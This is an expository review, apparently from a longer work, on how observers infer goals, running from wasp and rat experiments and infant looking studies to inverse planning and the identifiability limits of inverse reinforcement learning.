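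McGregor and colleagues show that every system fits some description of this kind. For example, a description in which success is impossible makes every policy optimal, because all policies have the same zero chance of success. This description is trivial because it fits every system equally well.

A stricter requirement is that the description make this policy the only optimal one. This is possible if and only if the policy is deterministic. To see why, suppose a system turns left with probability *q* and right otherwise, where *q* is neither 0 nor 1. If turning left succeeds with probability *a* and turning right with probability *b*, the system's overall chance of success is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. This is an average, so it can match the larger of *a* and *b* only if the two are equal, in which case always turning left does just as well.

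For any deterministic policy, in contrast, an observer can invent a world in which the first departure from that policy makes later success impossible. Until it departs, a system might have a 1/2 chance of succeeding at each step. A system that never departs will eventually succeed with probability 1. One that departs at its third step has had only two chances, so it succeeds with probability 3/4.

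The same policy can be the only optimal one for many very different combinations of world and goal, so a system's behaviour does not determine which combination describes it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. For this reason, they question whether anyone can distinguish agents from other systems by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

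This is a serious problem for a test that allows any goal in any imagined world. It is less damaging to Dennett, who never said that one consistent description was enough. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge leaving out his idea that the stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. Compression could capture part of that idea, by requiring that a goal shorten the description of a system's behaviour. Saying that a system wants to do exactly what it does fails this requirement, because the observer still has to list everything it does. But a stone's supposed goal of staying where it is can be stated in very few words, so compression does not exclude every trivial case. The goal-based description would also have to do better than the best description without a goal, which brings back the difficulty about the thermostat. Some recent measures of goal-directedness in AI systems depend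 on such comparisons.

Internal limits also matter in the formal treatment. A system may be unable to reach the best policy because it has too little memory, so McGregor and colleagues allow an observer to compare it only with systems that have the same limit. They use a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, the driver must pass the first exit and take the second, but the exits look the same and he cannot remember whether he has passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability *p* at each exit, he succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which reaches its maximum of one in four when *p* is one half.

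For a driver with no memory, the best way to reach the second exit is to toss a coin at each exit. A driver with a good memory who did not care where he left the road might do the same. Their policies would be identical, so an observer would have to know what each could remember before concluding that the driver with no memory was trying to reach the second exit.

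## Experiments that test for a goal by changing conditions, 1973 to now

In 1973 Dennett quoted a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* as an example of behaviour that looks thoughtful but has a purely mechanical explanation. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the mouth of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes in alone as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. Dennett took the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, in which this happens forty times and the wasp never pulls the cricket straight in.

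Moving the cricket while a wasp is stocking its nest suggests that each step merely triggers the next, although an undisturbed wasp appears careful. But Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origins and found that the usual version leaves out the wasps that stop repeating themselves.

### Wasps that break the loop

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the test in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tested in her colony were just as persistent. In another colony of the same species, however, wasps skipped the inspection after a few trials and took the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a different species, and on the first day their wasp skipped the inspection at the fifth attempt. Keijzer found that the book Wooldridge probably used describes the Peckhams' result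 in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic version in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Getting stuck is therefore common in this species but far from universal.

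A wasp that keeps going back into its burrow may have a reason to. Brockmann thought the habit was useful because prey can easily jam in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had noticed in 1959 that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out facing their prey. Such a wasp would have to learn a new manoeuvre to skip the visit. Calling the repeated visits pointless assumes that the wasp goes in only to inspect the burrow.

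The Dutch zoologist Gerard Baerends and his future wife changed something closer to the apparent goal. They gave another digger wasp, *Ammophila adriaansei*, an artificial plaster nest and altered the number of caterpillars in it. How many more the wasp brought depended on what she had found when she inspected the nest, and the effect lasted into the next day. Yet when Baerends moved a caterpillar away from the entrance, wasps of this species repeated the visit up to twenty times. Whether the species looks flexible or mechanical therefore depends on what the experimenter changes, so an experimenter needs some way of choosing.

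### Powers's test for a controlled quantity

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, offered a general method. William Powers, an American control theorist, held that animals and people act to control what they sense, and that their movements matter to them only as a means of doing so. To find out what a system is controlling, an experimenter goes through four steps:

1. Guess which quantity the system is keeping steady.
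2. Work out how much a disturbance would change that quantity without any opposition.
3. Apply the disturbance and see whether the quantity changes much less than that.
4. Stop the system from sensing the quantity. If the guess is right, the quantity should now vary freely.

Powers demonstrated this with four short bars of light that moved up and down on a screen. A person used a control stick to move all four at once, two one way and two the other, while a computer added a different random movement to each. Powers asked the person to choose any one bar and hold it steady.

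The stick affects every bar, so watching the person's hand does not reveal which bar they chose, but the test does. If the stick's movements and the computer's pushes were unrelated, the variance of a bar's position (its average squared distance from its mean) would be the sum of the variances that each produced. Three of the bars varied about this much in long runs. The chosen bar varied far less, because the stick kept cancelling the computer's pushes on it. When Powers covered that bar with a strip of cardboard, the person could no longer control it, but covering the others made no difference.

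The person could detect the pushes only by their effect on the bars, so they could not have measured each push and compensated for it the way the filter with a gauge did in the earlier comparison with a feedback loop.

An ordinary search for stimuli can miss what a person is controlling. The stick's position normally had a correlation below 0.1 with the position of the controlled bar, but above 0.99 with the unseen push. A researcher looking for whatever best predicted the hand's movements would discard the bar, although the push could reach the person only through it.

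The test can identify what a person is controlling only if the experimenter's guesses include it. In another experiment, people kept two bars level with each other while both wandered up and down, or kept three in a straight line. Powers counted 16 things that a person could hold constant with this one stick, and someone who tested only the positions of single bars would have concluded that nothing was under control. The test also does not reveal why a person is controlling something. Powers's volunteers held a bar steady because he had asked them to, which an observer could not have learned from watching the bars.

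### When the response describes the surroundings

Powers drew a warning from the same mathematics. Suppose an organism senses a quantity *q*, which depends on its own output *o* and on an outside disturbance *d*:

*q* = *g*(*o*) + *d*.

Here *g* is the rule by which the output affects the quantity, and it belongs to the environment. If the organism succeeds in holding *q* at a preferred value *q*\*, then *g*(*o*) + *d* = *q*\*. Solving for the output gives

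*o* = *g*⁻¹(*q*\* − *d*),

where *g*⁻¹ is the rule *g* run backwards. An experimenter who varies *d* and records *o* will find a regular relation between stimulus and response. But the shape of this relation comes from *g*, and nothing in the formula describes how the organism turns what it senses into movement. Powers called this the behavioural illusion.

His example is a bird that turns its head to follow a bug. If its eyes are fixed in its head, the position of the bug's image on the retina depends on the difference between the bug's direction and the head's. A bird that keeps the image centred must therefore turn its head exactly as far as the bug moves. This geometry makes the response perfectly proportional, though a researcher who recorded it might credit the bird's nervous system with great precision. The nerves could be quite irregular as long as they kept bringing the image back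 to the centre.

Powers also produced the illusion on purpose. He programmed the computer so that the stick's effect on a single bar followed a cubic curve, *g*(*o*) = *Ao* + *Bo*³. If *A* and *B* are both 1, a stick position of 1 moves the bar by 2, and a position of 2 moves it by 10. A person can therefore cancel a push five times as strong by moving the stick only twice as far. The program causes this pattern, but an onlooker might conclude that people become less sensitive as a stimulus grows. Powers's practised subjects followed the predicted curve closely, and most noticed no difference from the ordinary task.

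The warning applies fully only when control is nearly perfect. Powers estimated that his subjects multiplied any error by at least 30, which means they cancelled about 97 per cent (30/31) of each disturbance. The small remaining errors, and the delays that appear when a disturbance changes quickly, do depend on the organism. So does *q*\*, which Powers identified with the organism's purpose.

Powers applied the formula to a rat that gets one food pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. If the rat maintains two pellets a minute, it will press 20 times a minute when each pellet takes ten presses and 40 times when each takes twenty. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute when each earned pellet takes ten presses, the rat should press only ten times a minute, and with two free pellets a minute it should stop. The rat's behaviour changes a great deal without any change in the rat itself.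 Powers acknowledged that the prediction would fail on extreme schedules, because the effort of pressing would become a disturbance too.

### Making the food unwanted

Powers's experiments disturbed the subject's surroundings but not its aim. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that did the reverse. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. For one group, they then paired the earned pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For the other group, they did the same with the free pellets. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no pellets.

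The rats that had become averse to the pellet they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. Both groups had been ill and had become averse to one of the foods, so illness in general does not explain the difference. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

The final test has to be run without food, because if pellets still arrived, a rat could learn on the spot that pressing now brought something nasty. Without them, it has to rely on what it learned before. According to Thorndike's law of effect, food had strengthened the habit of pressing, and the later illness should have left that habit intact because it did not follow any pressing. The rats seem instead to have combined two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet is no longer worth having.

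A follower of Hull could still say that the illness had weakened the slight anticipatory eating response that kept the rats pressing. Later experimenters made this explanation harder to defend by training each rat to press two levers, each for a different food, and letting it eat its fill of one food before the test. The rat presses the lever for that food less than the other one, although its surroundings and general hunger are the same for both.

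A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food may not have learned that the food is now worth less to it. Psychologists found that rats trained while hungry and tested when well fed often press as hard as before, unless they have already eaten that food on a full stomach and found it less attractive. An experimenter who didn't give them this experience could wrongly conclude that the rats press regardless of the food's value, when they just don't know it has fallen.

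### Belief, desire and the receding food

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned this reasoning into two criteria for explaining an action by a belief and a desire. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on the animal's knowledge that it causes the outcome, and the desire criterion requires it to depend on the outcome's current value to the animal. If a rat stops pressing the lever in the devaluation test, this is evidence that it meets both criteria, because it needs to know what the lever produces and how much it now wants that food.

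Wayne Hershberger's experiment with chicks, published in 1986, shows how an animal can look purposeful and fail the belief criterion. Hershberger put the chicks in a runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick at twice its speed. Running 10 centimetres towards the cup therefore widened the gap by 10 centimetres, and backing away by the same distance narrowed it by 10. The chicks could get the food only by running away from it, but they kept chasing it.

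In an ordinary runway, an observer cannot tell whether a chick approaches food because it knows that running closes the gap or because the sight of food draws it forward. Hershberger's reversal separates the two explanations and favours the second. It does not prove that the chicks lacked this knowledge, because a strong tendency to approach food might have overridden it. The chicks would also satisfy the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour, since signals from the cup guided them throughout the chase, even though they apparently did not know what effect their movements had.

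Powers had briefly put people in a similar position. In a harsher version of his cubic experiment, the stick worked in reverse near the centre of its range, so trying to correct an error made it larger. Some people complained that the handle was broken, but they learned to jump quickly across the reversed region. Their problem was easier than the chicks', because the stick worked normally outside that region, while the cup receded wherever the chick was.

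### From action to habit

In 1982 Adams reported that the result of the devaluation test depends on how much the rats have practised. He let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others 500, then made the pellets unwanted. When he tested them without food, the rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much. By the usual definition, the pressing of the 500-pellet rats had become a habit, a response that the surroundings trigger whether or not the animal still wants the result.

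This is a problem for anyone who uses persistence as a mark of purpose. McDougall would have expected a purposive animal to keep trying, but when a rat keeps pressing after it no longer wants the food, its persistence counts against the view that it is pressing for the food. Nobody could have learned this by watching the two groups during training, because every press then earned food that the rats wanted.

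Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, so practice alone may not produce them. A well-trained rat presses so steadily that it has little chance to notice what happens when it presses less. Some reward schedules also make the connection weak from the start. If a pellet becomes available about every ten seconds, a rat earns about six a minute whether it presses once a second or five times, whereas if each pellet requires ten presses, pressing twice as fast earns twice as many. Dickinson found that brief training with a weak connection also encourages habits, and concluded that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit".

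### What brain lesions added

If pressing can come under two kinds of control, it should be possible to remove one and leave the other. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine reported in 2004 that rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, still pressed less for a food they no longer wanted after training that made pressing habitual in intact rats. In 2005 they and Sean Ostlund reported that damage to the rear of the inner part had the opposite effect. These rats kept pressing for unwanted food after training that left intact rats sensitive to the food's value.

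The results are good evidence that goal-directed action and habit depend on different parts of the brain, rather than on different amounts of the same process. They also mean that two rats can fail the devaluation test for different reasons, one because it has acquired a strong habit and the other because it has lost the ability to act on a goal.

An animal may also fail the test because of poor memory. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning (2000)* describes rats with damage to the part of the cortex that deals with taste. They learned to press a lever or pull a chain as well as other rats did, but letting them eat their fill of one food had less effect than usual on how hard they worked for it. This happened only in tests without food. A likely explanation is that the damaged rats could not remember what the food was now worth, although they could judge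 it when they tasted it. An observer who saw only the tests without food would have mistaken this failure of memory for a habit.

### The search for habits in people

People pass the devaluation test easily, and experimenters long had trouble making them fail it. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press buttons for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one. In 2018 this was still the only published human study to show habits growing with practice. That year, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five attempts to produce the effect in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, including two close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

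| Task | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials with each signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials with each signal |
| Press a key to win fictitious coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials with each signal, both in the same person |
| Press a button for chocolates or corn chips | 64 | One day or three days |
| Press a button for chocolates or popcorn | 51 | One day or three days |

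To devalue a shock, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. People then reduced their responses to that side's signal by an average of 74 percentage points, but hardly changed their responses to the other. The amount of training made no reliable difference in this or the other experiments, although its overall effect in the noise experiment was close to significant. Even there, the results did not fit a habit, because people with 96 trials did no worse than those with four.

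The corn-chip experiment is especially hard to explain away. People who trained for three days had pressed 8,642 times on average, against 1,897 for those who trained for one. A reward became available only about every ten seconds, which on Dickinson's account should have encouraged habits. Yet the three-day group pressed 0.44 more times a second than in training for the snack they still wanted, and 0.40 fewer for the other. The one-day group pressed 0.42 more and 0.24 fewer. If anything, the people with more practice were more selective, though the difference was not statistically significant.

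These failures do not show that people lack habits, because a volunteer who has just watched someone remove an electrode knows what the experiment is about and can easily override a habit for a few minutes. But they do weaken some conclusions drawn from patients. For example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes, which some researchers took as a sign of unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that if more practice does not affect the test, the patients' results may instead reflect weak goal-directed control. The test measures the balance between habit and goal-directed control, and the studies of rats with brain lesions had already shown that a change in either can alter the result.

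Later experimenters have had more success by changing the setting. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who had practised more and won more, were more likely to remain goal-directed. This fits Dickinson's view that repetition alone does not determine whether behaviour becomes habitual, though keen players may also have paid more attention to what their actions earned.

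*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that people responded inflexibly after a single session of about an hour, in a task designed to measure habits separately from people's control over them. But the experimenters had to exclude about half the participants in one version and about 30 per cent in another, where a small penalty for errors discouraged people from making minimal effort. They have also not yet checked whether people who respond inflexibly in the task have stronger habits in everyday life.

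### Simple learners that look like planners

Many researchers now describe the contrast between actions and habits in terms from computer science. A model-based learner chooses actions using what it has stored about where each one leads, while a model-free learner stores only how much reward each action has brought in the past. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, a popular test for distinguishing the two that does not require devaluation.

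In a simplified version, a rat can go left or right. Left leads to room A on eight trials out of ten and to room B on the other two, and right does the opposite. One room is much more likely to contain food, and which one changes from time to time. Suppose the rat goes left, ends up in room B, and finds food there. A simple model-free learner will go left again because left just led to food, while a planner will go right because right leads to room B more often. Researchers therefore treat a switch after a rare but successful trial as a sign of planning.

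Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed by simulation in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that this inference can fail. They gave a model-free learner a little memory, so that it could learn a separate habit for each way the previous trial might have ended. In the simplified task, it needs only four:

| How the last trial ended | Learned habit |
|---|---|
| Food in room A | Go left |
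| No food in room A | Go right |
| Food in room B | Go right |
| No food in room B | Go left |

Ordinary reward is enough to teach these habits, because food tends to stay in one room for many trials. Like the planner, the learner then switches after finding food in room B by a rare route, but it has no record that going right usually leads to room B. The learner resembles the robot with a lookup table, except that its table is small enough for a rat to learn.

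The simulations show that the usual sign of planning is ambiguous, though not that any rat or person solves the task this way. Long training makes the problem worse because it gives an animal thousands of trials to learn the four habits. Swapping the routes, so that left now usually led to room B, could help. A planner that discovered the swap could change all four choices at once, while the simpler learner would have to unlearn its habits one by one. Even then, an experimenter would have to rule out a learner with a somewhat larger memory that had met such swaps before.

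It is also doubtful whether model-free learning and habit are the same thing. When the phone-game researchers measured both in the same people, those who relied more on model-free learning were more likely to stay goal-directed after devaluation. Model-based learning was unrelated to either outcome. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but researchers who use one test in place of the other now have to show that the two measure the same thing.

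## Working out which goal an agent has, 1944 to now

When psychologists made one food unwanted and watched whether a rat still worked for it, they had already guessed the rat's goal. An observer without such a guess has many goals to choose from. Scheffler's cat at the mousehole, for instance, might be waiting for a mouse or a bird. People still usually settle on one goal quickly, even when nothing they are watching has a goal.

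### Triangles with motives

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, psychologists at Smith College in Massachusetts, made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. The film shows a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc, and a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she eventually called the large triangle "he". The others all described living things, usually people, and 19 students told a connected story.

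Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five of them used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, but they disagreed about why it was fighting the small one. Half thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman, the disc. In other accounts, the large triangle was a witch trying to catch two children, or a mother angry with her children for coming home late.

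A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, and their stories varied much more. In the original, the large triangle follows the other two shapes round the house, and almost every viewer said it was chasing them. In the reversed film, the other two shapes follow the large triangle. Nine viewers clearly said who was causing this movement. Four of them thought the smaller shapes were chasing the large triangle, and five thought the triangle was leading them, for example to show them a house it wanted to rent out. Heider and Simmel compared this to seeing two animals run through high grass. If a dog runs behind a rabbit, we see a chase, but if a small rabbit runs behind a big one, we see the small one following.

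They concluded that "we cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves". When the disc went into the house, 33 of the 36 people in the second group said it was afraid or wanted shelter, and they based this on the fight outside rather than on the disc's path.

Heider and Simmel's results show how readily people attribute goals and how much they rely on the surroundings when they do so. They were not asking whether the observers' answers were correct. But because the cardboard shapes had no motives, the results also show that observers can agree almost unanimously about a goal that does not exist. Agreement between observers is therefore poor evidence that a system has a goal.

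### Infants and the missing obstacle

Heider and Simmel's students had spent years watching people, so the film might have reminded them of familiar scenes. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed similar animations to infants, who have seen much less. Infants cannot answer questions, so the researchers repeated an event until the infants looked at it less, then changed something and timed how long the infants looked. Longer looking suggests the infants did not expect what they saw.

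Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues reported the first of these studies in 1995, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. In the animation, a ball jumped over an obstacle and came to rest against another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed the ball jumping as before and, in a separate event, going straight to the second ball. An infant who had only got used to the movement should look longer at the straight path, which is new.

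Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports that infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, but does not report this effect for the six-month-olds the researchers also tested. Other infants first saw the ball jump with the obstacle behind it, so the jump was unnecessary. These infants did not show the same preference in the test, so the jump surprised infants only if it had previously been useful.

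Csibra's explanation is that infants assume a movement is an efficient way to reach an end in its surroundings, so they can work out the movement, the end or the surroundings from the other two. He and his colleagues tested whether 12-month-olds could work out an end that they never saw. A large ball followed a small one, which slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers while the large ball went round them. Both then left the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still went round than if it went through. In a second test, the infants saw the small ball stop, and they looked longer if the large ball went past it than if it stopped beside it. They seemed to expect the large ball to catch the small one, although they had never seen it do so.

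It is less clear whether the infants attributed a mind to the ball. The 1995 paper used Dennett's term "intentional stance", but Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, proposed that one-year-olds need only a "teleological stance", which relates an action to its end without attributing beliefs or desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives an end, while "It wanted to be on the other side" describes the chicken's state of mind. Experiments with a visible obstacle cannot show which kind of explanation an infant uses, because nothing suggests that the ball is mistaken about its surroundings.

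An experiment with mistaken agents is more informative. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* describes an online version in which infants watched rabbits open boxes, one of which held a toy that a character wanted. When the rabbits knew where the toy was, infants preferred to look at the rabbit that opened that box. When the rabbits wrongly believed the toy was still in its original box, infants preferred the rabbit that opened that one. The preferences were small, at 58 and 57 per cent against 50 for no preference, but they suggest that infants consider what an agent believes as well as what is true.

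Liu and Spelke (2017) also raise the possibility of a simpler explanation for the jumping ball, that infants merely expect goal-directed things to cross flat surfaces while facing their goals. A pointless jump would then surprise them even if they had no idea of efficiency. This explanation does not cover a result from *Dangerous Ground*, in which one-year-olds saw an agent choose between jumping a deep trench and a shallow one with the same movement. In a repeat of the experiment with the main analysis fixed in advance, infants looked for an average of 22.4 seconds when the agent chose the deep trench and 17.6 seconds when it chose the shallow one. The experiment tests sensitivity to danger, not to wasted effort, but it suggests that infants consider more than the shape of a movement.

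Some psychologists think infants learn about other people's goals from their own reaching. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, replies that infants understand actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier. Another objection is that the theory does not explain how infants learn their own goals if all they experience is light, sound and movement. Dewey would have denied that a child's experience begins with such sensations. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports a finding that also counts against learning from familiar movements. Infants of six to eight months looked longer at someone who needlessly moved objects out of the way than at someone who snaked around an obstacle in a way no human body can.

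Some caution is still appropriate, because a well-known related result did not replicate. Earlier research found that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down, but *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), a joint study by many laboratories, found no such preference. That study did not test whether infants expect agents to act efficiently.

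### Inverse planning

The jumping ball might be trying to reach the other ball or just the place where the other ball is. Amanda Woodward had tested a similar pair of possibilities in 1998. She repeatedly showed infants as young as six months a hand grasping one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the other toy than when it went to the new place for the same toy. As Csibra points out, the infants may only have linked the hand with the toy, without thinking that it moved in order to get the toy. But Woodward's swap shows how an observer can distinguish two goals that previously led to the same behaviour.

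In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. They called it inverse planning, because the observer starts with a model of how an agent would plan for each possible goal and then works back from the actions to the goal. The calculation uses Bayes's rule:

*P*(goal | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | goal) × *P*(goal).

Here *P*(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any actions, and *P*(actions | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

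Suppose an agent stands between a red cup on its right and a blue cup on its left, and steps right. Before the step, an observer thinks three goals equally likely: to get the red cup, to avoid the blue cup, or to get the blue cup. An agent with either of the first two goals would step right with probability 0.9, and an agent with the third would do so with probability 0.1. After seeing the step, the observer gives each of the first two goals a probability of about 0.47, which is 0.9 divided by the total of 1.9.

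More steps to the right soon rule out the blue cup as the goal, but they never show whether the agent wants the red cup or wants to avoid the blue one. Every step is equally likely under both goals, so both probabilities approach one half. If the observer had started out thinking one goal twice as likely as the other, that ratio would never change.

A different layout can distinguish these goals. After the agent's first step, the observer moves the blue cup so that both cups are on the right. An agent avoiding the blue cup should now usually go left, while one that wants either cup should go right. The table shows what happens if the agent steps right again.

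| Goal | After one step right | Chance of stepping right in the new layout | After a second step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the red cup | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Avoids the blue cup | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Wants the blue cup | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The observer has to know which goals to separate before choosing a useful layout. The calculation also divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if the true goal is missing. For example, an agent that simply likes to go right would have taken both steps, and the observer could not have told from the table that this possibility was missing.

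The observer also has to know how reliably the agent acts on its goals. In a common model called noisy rationality, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(*β* × value), where *β* is larger for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. With two actions, odds of nine to one mean that *β* times the difference in value is about 2.2. A careless agent with a strong preference and a careful agent with a weak one can both produce these odds, so the observer cannot infer the strength of the preference from them without knowing *β*.

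### Different rewards, same behaviour

Computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward function and a program learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows the policy and tries to recover the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. They pointed out that a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as does McGregor and colleagues' description with no chance of success. They therefore looked for a reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the all-zero function, but the agent's real preferences may not be the ones that give its policy the largest advantage.

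Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which differences between reward functions an observer could never detect in a known environment, even with unlimited data.

One of these differences comes from potential shaping, which had been known since 1999. It replaces a reward *R* for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a* with

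*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Φ gives each state an arbitrary number, or zero if the state ends the task, and *γ* is a discount below 1 that the agent applies for each step it waits. Suppose a corridor has a start square, a middle square and a square with a cup. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that gets 10 for reaching the cup and nothing for anything else values the walk at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the reward comes on the second step. Now let Φ be 5 in the middle and zero elsewhere. A second agent with the shaped reward gets 4.5 for stepping to the middle and 5 for going on to the cup, so it also values the walk at 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. If it turns back from the middle, it loses 5, so the round trip is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, as it is for the first agent.

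The two agents behave identically, although the second seems to value the middle square for itself and the first values it only as a way to the cup. Blocking or lengthening the corridor would not help an observer tell them apart, because shaping leaves the best policies the same in every environment. This matters little for predicting what an agent will do, but it matters more for working out which of its results are ends and which are only means.

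Another difference concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose a machine gives coffee half the time and tea half the time, and an observer has worked out that an agent values pressing the button at 5. The agent might value coffee at 10 and tea at zero, or coffee at 1,000 and tea at −990, since both average 5. If someone adjusts the machine to give coffee 60 per cent of the time, pressing the button is worth 6 to the first agent and 204 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that a reward function learned in one environment may give any value to actions whose probable results have changed. Watching the agent use the original machine cannot rule out the value of 1,000, though the observer may have other good reasons to dismiss it as absurd. Offering the agent coffee and tea separately would help.

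The theorem depends on letting rewards vary with the result of an action. If the agent cared only about pressing the button and not about what came out, the problem would not arise. All these results also assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. With the right model, the observer can learn from the agent's mistakes. An agent that always takes the better of two options reveals only which one it prefers, but if it sometimes takes the worse one, the observer can infer how strong the preference is from how often it does so. An observer with the wrong model would misread the same mistakes.

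### Wanting the opposite

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without knowing how the agent chooses. In their model, a planner, *p*, turns the agent's reward function, *R*, into its policy, and includes all the agent's biases and failures of reasoning. The observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

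"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018) shows that any reward function fits any policy if the observer is free to choose the planner. An agent that maximises *R*, for example, acts exactly like one that minimises −*R*. The table gives four accounts of a woman who always goes to the red cup.

| What she supposedly wants | How she supposedly chooses |
|---|---|
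| The red cup | She does what best gets her what she wants |
| Anything but the red cup | She does what worst gets her what she wants |
| Nothing | She goes to the red cup whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She takes whichever action she likes best at that moment |

Changing the layout does not help to tell the four accounts apart here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and all four accounts fit that behaviour. Her smile when she gets the cup does not help either, because it is more behaviour, and an observer who thinks she wants the opposite can count it as one more mistake.

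Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an account. Turning the ordinary account into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs. The account on which the agent wants nothing is also short, since it needs only a description of her policy and an instruction to follow it. Any correct account must contain enough information to produce her policy, so none can be much shorter.

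Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a true account of a person's preferences would be longer than these empty ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to say how much of each price came from this bias and how much from wanting the goods, but the prices do not contain that information. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. All their claims about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true account was very short. The argument about opposites does not depend on the conjecture, and it already shows that simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

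For a simple machine, there seems to be no real difference between the opposite accounts. A program that looks for the route with the lowest cost can equally be described as looking for the one with the highest reward, and we could not tell from its code that one description is truer. It is much harder to believe this about people, because helping a woman who wants the red cup is very different from helping one who dreads it and cannot stop herself. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that would learn what people want in order to help them, and such a machine would have to choose between the accounts.

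Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which specify what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which desires are likely. Dennett's rule that we should attribute the desires a creature ought to have is one such assumption. Assuming that people are perfectly rational would rule out the opposite account, but it would also treat every bias as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share weaker assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Shared assumptions would also explain why Heider and Simmel's students agreed that the disc was hiding.

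### What narrows the choice

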